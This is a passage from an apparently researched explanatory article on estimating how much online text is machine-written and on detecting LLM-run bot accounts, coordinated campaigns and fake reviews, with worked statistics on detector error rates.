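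The method's error stayed below 2.4 percentage points on test mixtures from conferences it had not been fitted to. The best of three detectors that classified texts individually had errors of up to 11.2 points.

The method does much worse on single texts. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) applied it to abstracts of Japanese research projects, and the estimated machine-written share averaged 14.9% for human-written texts and 88.8% for machine-written ones. One likely reason is that an estimated share can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors in a short text can only push the estimate towards the middle.

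### Complaints, press releases and job postings

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied the method to text from January 2022 to September 2024. Their data included 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 537,413 corporate press releases and 15,919 United Nations press releases. To produce the machine reference text, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo reduce old human texts to bullet points and then expand them into full texts.

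In tests on text written in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, mixed with 0% to 25% machine text, the method always overestimated the machine-written share, by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The published shares aren't corrected for this error, but the test results allow a rough correction. For complaints, for example, a true share of 15% gave an estimate of 17.1%, and a true share of 17.5% gave 19.4%, so the published estimate of 17.7% corresponds to a true share of about 15.7%.

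| Collection | Published estimate | True share that would give this estimate in the tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Consumer complaints, August 2024 | 17.7% | 15.7% |
| Press releases on Newswire, September 2024 | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Press releases on PRNewswire, September 2024 | 16.5% | 13.4% |
| UN press releases, third quarter of 2024 | 13.7% | 10.6% |

The study also covered 304 million LinkedIn job postings up to October 2023. The estimate was 3% to 4% for all postings, but 14.1% for companies founded after 2015 that rarely advertised jobs.

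The machine text in the test mixtures came from the same prompts as the reference text, so the tests show that the method still works after human writing has changed for a year or so. They don't show that people who complain about their bank prompt a chatbot the same way. To check whether the choice of model mattered, Liang, Zhang and colleagues used two versions of GPT-4 to produce the reference text for press releases. The trends were similar, and the newest version gave slightly higher estimates.

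Comparisons between groups need particular care. An estimated 19.9% of complaints from areas with fewer graduates were machine-written, compared with 17.4% elsewhere. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it is about the same size as the method's error in the tests. If people in the two kinds of area write differently without AI, the error could also differ between them.

The estimates levelled off from late 2023, either because most people inclined to use a chatbot were already doing so or because the text had become harder to recognise. Visokay and colleagues found that machine-written text on the web grew faster after January 2025, which suggests that any plateau was temporary, although web pages are a different kind of text.

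### Excess vocabulary

The excess-vocabulary method needs no machine-written reference text. It compares how often a word appears with how often it would have appeared if earlier trends had continued. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 15.1 million abstracts. In 2024, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected from the 2021 and 2022 trend. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, which suggests that a language model had processed at least 5.2% of that year's abstracts.

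The true share is higher than the gap because some processed abstracts don't contain the word, and others would have contained it even without processing. Kobak and colleagues raised the lower bound by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. A list of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%, and a separate list of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, derive a tighter bound from the mixture formula. If a word appears in a share $q$ of documents and would have appeared in a share $p$ without language models, then

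$$b = \frac{q-p}{p_{\text{LLM}}-p} \ge \frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

because $p_{\text{LLM}}$, the word's frequency in text that a model has written or edited, can't exceed 1. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The simple gap is 17 points, and the tighter bound is 17/67, or 25%. With a long enough list, nearly every processed text contains at least one of the words, so $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is close to 1 and the bound is close to the true share. This gave 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers.

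The 89% is the share of papers written at least partly with a model, so it cannot be compared with a share of machine-written sentences. In random 255-word samples, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

The method works well for scientific abstracts because there are millions of them and their style used to change slowly. It can go wrong if the topics change. In 2021, the share of abstracts containing "covid", "pandemic" or either of two related words was 6.9 percentage points above the trend, a rise unrelated to AI. Kobak and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only style words. On a review site, new products and new slang could cause similar jumps. People may also adopt words from chatbots, or avoid words like "delve" because they are now associated with AI. Holzwarth and colleagues expect such effects to be smaller than those of direct editing,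 and note that over 70% of respondents in a mid-2025 survey of researchers used language models for writing help.

### Medium, Quora and Reddit

Sun and colleagues ran their trained detector on 2.4 million texts from three sites, each at least 150 characters long. The table gives the false-positive rates from their tests and the share of texts the detector flagged on each site.

| Site | False-positive rate | Flagged before ChatGPT | Flagged later |
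|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medium | 1.82% | about 1.8% | 37.03% (October 2024) |
| Quora | 1.36% | 2.06% (early 2022) | 38.95% (August 2023), about 20% (autumn 2024) |
| Reddit | 1.70% | about 1.3% | 2.45% (2024) |

These are raw shares, not corrected for false positives or false negatives. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) cites the Reddit result as an estimate that around 2.5% of posts were AI-generated, but that figure is the flagged share, rounded.

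Correcting the estimated share requires a true-positive rate, the fraction of machine-written texts that the detector catches. The detector classified 98.4% of the Reddit texts in Sun and colleagues' benchmark correctly, so 98% is a reasonable starting point. It may catch far fewer machine-written comments outside the benchmark, so the table also shows the result for a rate of 60%.

| False-positive rate assumed | Corrected share if the detector catches 98% | Corrected share if it catches 60% |
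|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| 1.30%, from Reddit before ChatGPT | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 1.70%, from the tests | 0.8% | 1.3% |

The rate of 1.70% is probably too high for these comments, because it gives an estimated machine-written share of about −0.4% for early 2022. The pre-ChatGPT rate of 1.30% is a better choice, although the drift in human writing discussed in the previous section could still explain the whole rise.

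On Medium, the correction only lowers the share from 37% to 36%. The definition of machine-written text matters much more. Sun and colleagues counted human posts polished by a model as machine-written in their training data, so the 36% may include many posts that bloggers drafted themselves.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used 223,775 comments to compare communities where people seek information with other communities. Fast-DetectGPT showed a 5.7% fall in machine-written comments in the informational communities relative to the others, while Binoculars showed no such fall. Neither detector showed machine-written comments growing faster in the informational communities, but this comparison would not reveal an equal rise in both groups.

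### Long comments in 51 Reddit communities

La Cava and colleagues collected 38 million comments posted in 51 large Reddit communities between January 2022 and December 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT to score the 9.0 million comments with at least 250 tokens, and counted a comment as machine-written only if the estimated probability was at least 0.99.

The flagged share was low in most communities, and in r/politics it never exceeded 1.28%. The highest monthly figures were 8.46% in r/teenagers (February 2023), 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice (July 2023) and 6.33% in r/askscience (July 2023). These are the largest of up to 1,836 monthly figures, so chance may have inflated some of them, especially in months with few long comments.

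La Cava and colleagues call their estimates very conservative and say that they can't determine the exact share. But even with a strict threshold, the flagged share is below the true share only if missed machine-written comments outnumber wrongly flagged human ones. If 1% of comments were machine-written and the detector caught half of them, its false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.5%. The study gives no false-positive rate for Reddit comments.

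Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled the estimate. The extra comments could be machine-written ones that the stricter threshold missed or human-written ones flagged by mistake, and the doubling alone doesn't show which. Someone who knew the false positive and false negative rates at each threshold could correct the two estimates, which should then agree.

The r/teenagers figures are a reason for caution, because the detector flagged comments there even before ChatGPT was released. Many of these comments were repetitive and had no punctuation. La Cava and colleagues suspect that people produced them with older text-generation tools, but a teenager who pastes the same line repeatedly also produces very predictable text.

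### Wrong reference text and light editing

Like trained detectors, mixture estimates depend on machine examples that resemble the text people actually generate. Suppose "seamless" appears in only 7% of the machine-written reviews, instead of the 12% in the investigator's reference text, because sellers tell their chatbots to avoid advertising language. The same 3.5% would then mean a share of 1.5/5, or 30%, twice the original estimate. Basing the estimate on more words doesn't help if the sellers' instructions affect those words too.

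This problem has affected real estimates. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies that estimated the machine-written share of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 at 35% and 18%. The studies used different prompts and models for their reference text. *Beyond Via* (2026) extends the mixture to many models and prompts, each with its own share, which should help if they include the ones people use.

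Lightly edited texts pose a different problem, because it is unclear whether to count them as human or machine text. When Liang, Izzo and colleagues had ChatGPT correct the typos and grammar in human-written peer reviews, their estimates of the machine-written share barely rose. When a model had expanded an outline into a full review, the method counted nearly all of the result as machine text. Both outcomes fit the definition of machine-written text. Polished drafts fall somewhere in between, and a change in how people polish their writing could look like a change in how many texts they generate.

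An estimate of the share of machine-written sentences doesn't show how those sentences are distributed across documents. If 16% of the sentences in a set of complaints are machine-written, a model may have written 16% of the complaints in full, or a few sentences in each.

The estimated share can help an investigator decide how far to trust individual flags. With a false-positive rate of 1.30% and a true-positive rate of 98%, about half of the Reddit comments that Sun and colleagues' detector flagged in 2024 were human-written, compared with about 3% of the flagged texts on Medium. But an investigator can't tell from the share which flagged texts people wrote, or who posted the machine-written ones.

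## From scored posts to automated accounts

To find accounts that post machine-written text, an investigator can combine the scores of all the posts from each account. A detector that is barely better than guessing on one post can be fairly accurate on a hundred, if each post adds new evidence. But the combined score measures only how machine-like the account's writing is. To tell whether software runs the account, the investigator also needs other evidence, such as when the account posts and which other accounts behave the same way.

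### Averaging an account's scores

Suppose that the scores of human and machine posts follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a $d$ of only 0.178, so the two curves overlap almost completely.

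If a person wrote every post on one account and a model wrote every post on another, averaging each account's $n$ independent scores leaves the gap between the centres unchanged and divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 posts per account, the gap measured in standard deviations grows from 0.178 to 0.178 × √100 = 1.78, and the AUC is Φ(1.78/√2) = Φ(1.26), or about 0.90.

Posts from the same account are not independent, because people have lasting habits. A man who posts short, formal updates about train times will get machine-like scores on most of them. Collecting more of his posts gives a more precise estimate of his own average, but that average is high to begin with. If $\rho$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between accounts, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance for single posts, the variance of an account's average is

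$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

More posts shrink the second term but not the first. The table shows the resulting AUC for a detector with an AUC of 0.55 on single posts.

| Posts per account | Independent posts | $\rho$ = 5% | $\rho$ = 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | over 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

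When $\rho$ is 10%, even a thousand posts are worth only about ten independent ones.

There is also a theoretical limit on how well any detector can do. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives it as

$$\mathrm{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

Here $TV$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 if people and the model are equally likely to write any given text, and 1 if they never write the same text. If $TV$ is 0.05 for single posts, no detector can have an AUC above 0.55 on them. For sets of independent posts, $TV$ approaches 1 as the sets get larger, so the limit on AUC rises. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that detection is possible with enough texts whenever human and machine text differ at all, and that dependent texts generally require larger samples. The proof is about the best possible detector, which would need to know exactly how likely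 people and the model are to write each text.

Averaging works less well on accounts that mix human and machine posts. If a model wrote only 20 of the 100 posts in the first example, the gap between the averages would be a fifth as large, and the AUC would be 0.60 instead of 0.90, even if the posts were independent.

Averaging also amplifies differences unrelated to language models. If the bots in a test mostly post about cryptocurrency, and that topic raises each score slightly, the averages can separate the bots from the humans very well. The detector would then seem good at finding bots but would also flag people who often post about cryptocurrency.

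### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer tried averaging on the botnet described in the first section. They had found it by searching for ChatGPT's refusal phrase, "as an ai language model", and noticing that several of the suspicious accounts that had posted it linked to the same three websites. They collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and named the botnet fox8, after one of the sites.

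The evidence that one operator ran these accounts is strong. All three websites were registered on 8 and 9 February 2023, and they shared an IP address and apparently a page design. Each account followed about 13 others in the group, with little variation, whereas the follower counts of ordinary users vary widely. The accounts also replied to one another far more often than other accounts that had posted the search phrase. Most of their favourite hashtags concerned cryptocurrency.

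The refusals also reveal some of the operator's instructions. Of 1,205 tweets that exposed the bots, 81% were refusals to write harmful or negative content, and 12% were replies to requests that ChatGPT couldn't fulfil, such as browsing Twitter. This doesn't show that most of the botnet's posts were hostile, because an instruction to write something cheerful would rarely trigger a refusal.

Yang and Menczer first tried Botometer, a widely used bot detector from Indiana University. It is a trained classifier that scores an account from 0 to 5, using more than 1,000 features of the account's profile, posts and social network. With a threshold of 2.5, it caught almost none of the fox8 accounts. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT's release, and the fox8 accounts had few of the usual signs of a bot. Most of the accounts were over seven years old, and they posted a mix of original tweets,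 replies and retweets.

The text detectors also performed poorly. When Yang and Menczer joined all of an account's tweets into one text, the OpenAI classifier gave most of the accounts scores near zero, possibly because the tweets didn't form a continuous passage. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to the refusals. But the OpenAI classifier gave most of the refusals high scores when it scored tweets one at a time, so Yang and Menczer averaged each account's tweet scores from that classifier.

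To compare the bots with people, they took 1,140 human accounts from four older bot-detection datasets, with tweets collected years before ChatGPT. The bots' scores averaged 57.7 and the humans' 48.6. A threshold of 52.7 gave the highest F1 score, 0.84, compared with 0.67 for flagging every account in this balanced set.

### Why the field test failed

In the field test described in the first section, this threshold flagged 41% of 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and few of the highest-scoring ones looked suspicious. The benchmark results had already implied a very high false-positive rate, although the score of 0.84 made the method sound much better.

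The standard deviation of the averages was 2.6 for bots and 9.7 for humans, probably because one operator wrote the bots' prompts while the humans were 1,140 different people. If both sets of averages follow bell curves, a threshold of 52.7 catches 97% of the bots and flags 34% of the humans. These rates give a precision of 74% on the balanced set and an F1 score of 0.84, as reported. If 1% of accounts were bots, precision would fall to about 3%.

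A false-positive rate of 34% explains most, but not all, of the flags in the field test. If the correction for estimating the share of machine-written text is applied to accounts, it gives a bot share of (41 − 34) / (97 − 34), or about 11%. Accepting this figure would be a serious mistake, because the random accounts differed from the benchmark humans in another way. Yang and Menczer had included every account with at least one suitable English tweet, and 717 of the 1,986 had fewer than four such tweets.

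An average of one or two scores varies much more than an average of a hundred, so accounts with few tweets are more likely to have very high or very low averages. The classifier also gave some very short texts high scores, which would have pushed more of these accounts over the threshold. Among the 1,269 accounts with at least four suitable tweets, scores did not differ significantly from those of the benchmark humans, so the extra flags probably came from short tweets written by humans.

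An investigator could avoid part of this problem by requiring a minimum number of posts and setting separate thresholds for accounts with few and many posts. But the minimum would leave out many accounts, including new bots that have hardly posted.

### Training on imitations of real users

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, tried to improve the text detector itself. They suspected that earlier training data was too artificial because researchers had mostly asked models to paraphrase posts or write from simple instructions, so they had language models imitate particular people in real conversations.

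Trokhymovych and colleagues collected messages by 6,326 people from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. For each person, a model read up to ten past conversations and wrote a short description, including the topics the person liked and disliked. Another model then received this description and a discussion the person had taken part in, and wrote a reply to replace the person's real message, at about the same length. In half of the set-ups, it also received the person's five most similar past discussions. They usually replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks, which might have shown that a text was machine-written. This produced 263,594 pairs of real and imitated messages.

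Since both messages in a pair reply to the same discussion, a classifier can't easily separate them by topic. Three transformers fine-tuned on these pairs had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.97 on messages from people who weren't in the training set. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, using multilingual scoring models instead of their usual ones, had AUCs of 0.67 and 0.68.

The imitations were harder to detect when the generator had been given the person's past discussions, and when the larger of the two generators wrote them. Longer messages were easier to detect. The best transformer's AUC rose from 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters to 0.99 on those of more than 150, and that of Binoculars rose from 0.62 to 0.78.

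Trokhymovych and colleagues then tested the detectors on the fox8 benchmark, which was not in any detector's training data. They scored each account by averaging the scores of its posts.

| Detector | AUC for single posts | AUC for accounts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Binoculars | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Transformer trained on MultiSocial | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| GECScore | 0.59 | 0.81 |
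| Sun and colleagues' detector | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Stylistic classifier trained on the imitations | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| mBERT, a transformer trained on the imitations | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Binoculars has the same AUC on single posts as the detector in the earlier calculation. Averaging a hundred independent posts would have raised that AUC to 0.90, but averaging up to 200 real tweets per account raised it to only 0.69. By the formula for bell curves, each account's tweets raised the AUC about as much as 15 independent tweets would have. The equivalent figure is 17 for Fast-DetectGPT and 15 for mBERT, so the three detectors gained about equally from averaging. mBERT did much better on accounts because it was already better on single posts.

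Most of the gain came from the first few posts. With 20 randomly chosen posts per account, mBERT's AUC was already about 0.97.

### How far to trust the 0.99

This result deserves to be taken seriously because mBERT learned from Reddit and Telegram messages. Training on part of fox8 could have taught it the habits of that particular botnet. The matched pairs also made it unlikely to associate cryptocurrency with machine text.

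The benchmark still makes the task easier than it would be on a live site. The human tweets are years older than the bots' tweets, and the bots all appear to come from one operator who mainly promoted cryptocurrency. A detector might give higher scores to promotional writing or to vocabulary from 2023, whoever wrote it. Averaging would turn even a slight bias of this kind into a large difference between accounts.

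*POLAR* (Bento, Buzelin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the fox8 bots and the humans are easy to tell apart. Its method computes an embedding of each user's language, then measures whether it is closer to one list of words than to another. The method isn't designed to detect machine text and computes these scores without bot or human labels, yet it separated the two groups cleanly. Part of the difference could still come from ChatGPT's style, but since it shows up in simple word associations, separating these groups is not a demanding test for a detector.

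Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that the fox8 botnet predates today's generators and that its bots were easy to spot because they had revealed themselves. A more demanding benchmark would compare fox8 with people who were tweeting about cryptocurrency in early 2023 and include botnets run by other operators.

On a site where 1% of accounts are bots, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 1% would probably still flag more people than bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their models to ban accounts automatically.

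### Profiles and behaviour

Other detectors combine text with evidence about what the account does. *TRACE-Bot* records whether each tweet is original, a retweet or a reply as a string of the letters O, R and P, then compresses the string with an ordinary file-compression program. A bot that keeps repeating "ORP" produces a string that compresses well, while a person's string should be less regular. TRACE-Bot combines this with scores from text detectors and the account's profile, including its name, description, age and follower count.

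TRACE-Bot classified 98.5% of accounts correctly on fox8 and 97.5% on BotSim-24, a benchmark with simulated bots. Its developers also trained versions with some of the evidence left out.

| Evidence used | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Sequence of tweet types only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Text-detector scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
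| Profile and sequence of tweet types | 98.0% | 98.5% |

The profile alone did as well as the full detector on fox8 and better on BotSim-24. Adding the text-detector scores to the other evidence classified only two more of the 456 test accounts correctly on fox8, and it lowered accuracy on BotSim-24. The text scores work fairly well alone, but they added almost nothing to the information in the profiles.

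These profiles may reflect how researchers put the dataset together. The fox8 humans come from older datasets, so their account details date from earlier years than the bots'. If Twitter changed a profile setting in between, that setting could separate the two groups perfectly even if it had nothing to do with automation. The tweet-type sequences have a similar weakness, because TRACE-Bot uses their compressed length as a feature, which could partly measure the number of tweets. Fox8 averages 131 tweets per bot and 191 per human. TRACE-Bot's developers split each dataset at random into training and test accounts, so any such quirk would appear in both.

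Bot researchers had run into this problem before. Walsh's *Study finds bot detection software isn't as accurate as it seems* describes a group at MIT that wanted to separate people from bots for a study of harmful information. When an ordinary machine-learning model immediately reached 99% accuracy on a public dataset, the group assumed they had done something wrong, one of them said.

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, looked for the simplest rules that would work on such datasets. On one popular dataset, they classified 98% of accounts correctly with a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The dataset's creators had taken its human accounts from an earlier project on natural disasters. On another dataset, checking whether Twitter had verified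 the account gave the right answer 82% of the time, only five percentage points below the best published detector.

If such rules reflected real differences between people and bots, they should work on other datasets too. Hays and colleagues trained a more flexible classifier on nine of ten datasets and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each dataset in turn. On six of the ten, its accuracy, averaged over bots and humans, was between 52% and 57%, where guessing gives 50%. It did best on datasets that shared accounts with the training data or were collected in similar ways.

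Hays and colleagues studied three of the four datasets that supplied fox8's human accounts. One of these, the source of a quarter of the fox8 humans, consists of accounts that used hashtags about the 2018 US elections. A one-question rule separated the bots in that dataset from the humans with 97% accuracy. Hays and colleagues did not test fox8 itself, but trying a one-question rule on it would be a useful check before crediting a complicated detector for a score above 98%.

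In *How to Protect the Public Opinion Against New Types of Bots?*, Reubold, Escher and colleagues (2022) use a stricter test called leave-one-botnet-out. They train a detector on every botnet in a collection except one, then measure how well it finds the one left out. Their own detector relies on tweets and measures of activity, and ignores details such as username length, which may be peculiar to one botnet. It outperformed Botometer on average across 20 datasets. The same test would be hard to run for bots that use language models, because researchers have few confirmed botnets of this kind.

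### Finding groups of coordinated accounts

An investigator with no confirmed bots can look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method that needs no labelled accounts for training.

The investigator first guesses what accounts in a campaign would need to have in common, such as links, images, hashtags or posting times. After leaving out accounts with too little activity to judge, the investigator lists the items each account used and measures the overlap between every pair of accounts. One common measure is the number of items both accounts used divided by the number at least one of them used. If account A shared links 1, 2, 3 and 4, and account B shared links 2, 3, 4 and 5, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. Popular items can count for less, since it is not suspicious for two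 people to share the day's biggest news story. The investigator then keeps only the pairs with the highest overlap and examines the groups of accounts these pairs form.

This method would have suited fox8, whose accounts shared links to the same three websites. It can also expose a fraud that a text detector would miss. Pacheco and colleagues found six Twitter accounts that took turns using seven usernames, some for supposed pro-Trump groups and some for anti-Trump groups. The accounts appeared to be raising money from both sides.

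Coordination doesn't imply automation, however. In several case studies, Pacheco and colleagues found likely bots and people working in the same campaigns. Coordination doesn't imply deception either, since fans of a band or members of a trade union may post the same link at the same hour. Reubold and colleagues cite earlier work in which a detector tuned to catch most malicious coordination also misclassified 46% of legitimate coordinated activity.

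In practice, the method sometimes uses labelled data. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) looks for accounts that share hashtags, links, images or similar text. The researchers labelled 618 pairs of images by hand to decide how similar two images had to be to count as copies. The threshold they chose found 64% of the exact duplicates.

### What varied wording does to coordination detection

A campaign used to need many writers to make every message different, but a language model can now reword one message for hundreds of accounts. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) notes that coordinated accounts also vary their posting times and adapt their language to the communities they target.

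Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured how much these tactics help. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in the Middle East in 2025, then added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels each to the data. For each invented channel, a language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, and up to four posts that pushed a fictional story. None of these posts appeared on Telegram. Because they knew which channels they had added, they could measure how well different detectors ranked those channels above the real ones.

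| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Identical text | All channels copy one text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Links | Posts share a link | 1.00 | No links | no better than chance |
| Words and short phrases | Reworded story with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague story without such names | 0.74–0.80 |
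| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One a day, with a vague story | 0.87–0.94 |

An operator can reword the text, spread out the posts and drop the links with almost no effort, and each change defeated the detector that relied on the signal it altered. Operators don't always do all three. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a group of accounts that used several AI tools for their voiceovers, probably to make the videos seem less alike. The accounts still used the same hashtags in the same order and posted at the same times.

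Comparing meanings worked best. The detector turns each post into an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings are close together even if one is in English and the other in Russian. It counts how often two channels publish similar posts within six hours of each other, then divides by the square root of the product of their numbers of posts. Two campaign channels with 200 posts each and 40 matches would have a connection strength of 40/200 = 0.20, while two news channels with 2,000 posts each and 100 matches would have a strength of only 100/2,000 = 0.05. Without this adjustment, the news channels would look more suspicious than the campaign channels, because they publish many posts about the same events.

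In the hardest campaign, each channel restated a vague story in its own style once a day. Despite an AUC of 0.87, on average fewer than one of the ten highest-ranked channels belonged to this campaign. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the campaign's channels also flagged 16.6% of the real ones. With ten campaign channels among about 195 real ones, that is about eight correct flags and 32 false ones.

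The detector wrongly flagged channels from some political groups more often than others. It flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the eight Israeli ones. It also flagged 29% of channels that collect reports from public sources. The exact percentages are uncertain because the groups are small, but channels that mostly relay the same reports will resemble one another.

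Antonakaki and Ioannidis also placed campaigns in a simulation where a language model also wrote the posts of 100 ordinary channels. Even the detector that compared meanings had an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.61. The simulated channels reacted to the same news in the same style, and a typical one had a coordination score about 40 times as high as its real counterpart. This is partly a flaw of the simulation, which used a single model, but real accounts could also become more alike if people use the same few chatbots to write about the day's news.

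Some of the simulated channels also picked up a campaign's story and repeated it in their own words. In each test of one reworded campaign, the detector wrongly flagged about 65 ordinary channels, 11 of which had done this. A detector that compares only what accounts post cannot distinguish a campaign's own accounts from those of people it has persuaded.

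## Fake reviews

An investigator who suspects a fake review often has only one short text from its author. *Combat AI With AI* (Gambetti and Han, 2023) describes earlier research on spammers who use an account for a single fake review, so a detector can't average scores across several reviews from the same account. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,000 sampled Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products had an average length of 30 words, and a tenth had fewer than four words. Reviews are also formulaic. Thousands of honest customers have written that the food was great and the staff were friendly, and a scoring model gives those words high probabilities whoever typed them. This may partly explain why Binoculars did so much worse on Yelp reviews than on essays.

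Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 UK government study which found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms were probably fake. The study counted reviews by paid human writers as well as those by language models, but detection research often calls every machine-written review "fake". Most of the experiments below therefore test whether machine-written reviews can be distinguished from human-written ones, not whether the reviewer used the product.

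### Early generators on Yelp

Before language models were good enough to write fake reviews, sellers had to pay people for them. In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017) found an average price of $19.60 per review in 20 forum posts about Yelp reviews. They then showed that a small neural network could write the reviews instead. They trained it on 617,000 five-star restaurant reviews to predict the next character, which took about 72 hours on one graphics card. To make a review fit a particular restaurant, a program replaced the review's food words with ones from that restaurant's existing reviews.

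The quality of the reviews depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a generator picks unlikely characters. The generator raises each character's probability to the power of 1/temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two characters have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06. At low temperatures the network repeated that the food was always great, while at high temperatures it wrote "Omgggg!" and its reviews were much harder to detect.

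Yao and colleagues first tried a classifier with 77 stylistic features, trained to separate reviews that Yelp's filter had rejected from those it had accepted. It caught 58% of the machine-written reviews generated at a temperature of 1, but only 18% of the reviews it flagged were machine-written. About 12% of the test reviews were machine-written, so it must have flagged roughly 35% of the genuine ones. The features that identify ordinary review spam were of little use for detecting machine-written reviews. Human readers flagged far fewer reviews. At the temperature that produced the most convincing reviews, they found 16% of the machine-written ones, and 41% of the reviews they flagged were machine-written.

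The defence that worked used two more neural networks, one trained on known machine-written reviews and one on real reviews. Each network reads a new review and gives a probability to every character that comes next. The detector then computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log\frac{P_{\text{machine}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P_{\text{real}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

where $N$ is the number of characters scored, and flags the review if the score is above zero. Suppose a review begins "The food is always g". If the next letter is "r", as in "great", the two networks might give it probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80, which adds 0.17 to the sum. If it is "l", as in "glorious", the probabilities might be 0.01 and 0.04, which subtracts 1.39.

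The detector had an F1 score of 0.98 at a temperature of 1 when trained on 120,000 reviews of each kind, compared with 0.55 for the stylistic features. When trained on only 1,000 of each kind, it scored 0.80. Ignoring reviews of under 300 characters raised this to 0.86, but many real reviews are shorter than that.

Yao and colleagues expected the defence to last because a small network can't store all the detail of human writing, and a larger one would cost an attacker too much to train. Doubling the size of their second-largest generator lowered the F1 score by only 2.7% and made training take more than five times as long. Their argument is weaker now because a seller can rent a far larger model instead of training one.

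The defence also needs samples of the attacker's own reviews. In *Stay On-Topic*, Juuti, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed how much this matters. They adapted a machine-translation system to "translate" a line of facts, such as a star rating, restaurant name, city and type of food, into a review. Without further changes, the system began 43% of its sentences with "Great food", so for each review they penalised a random set of words and any words already used. They also added a few typos.

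Juuti and colleagues then trained a classifier to separate human reviews from those of a generator they had built to Yao and colleagues' design. The classifier could not distinguish the translation system's reviews from human ones. Another classifier, trained on reviews that Yelp had rejected as fraudulent, rated the translation system's reviews as more like genuine reviews than fraudulent ones. But when Juuti and colleagues trained a detector on the translation system's reviews, it had an F1 score of 97%. They also tested twenty people with computing degrees, who knew that four of the 30 reviews they were shown were machine-written. The participants found 20% of the machine-written reviews, which was not significantly better than chance.

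Newer detectors still have this weakness to some degree. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained several types of detector on one collection of text and tested them on another, and every type lost between 5 and 30 points of AUC on a 100-point scale. That benchmark did not use reviews, so the loss on reviews could be larger or smaller.

### A GPT-3 detector applied to real reviews

Gambetti and Han used a much better generator, GPT-3. They had it write a review based on each of 12,000 New York restaurant reviews by "elite" users, whom Yelp vets. In a survey with 80 valid responses, people shown a human review and a GPT-3 review side by side picked out the GPT-3 one 57% of the time. A fine-tuned transformer classified 95.5% of test reviews correctly. Gambetti and Han then looked for machine-written reviews on Yelp itself.

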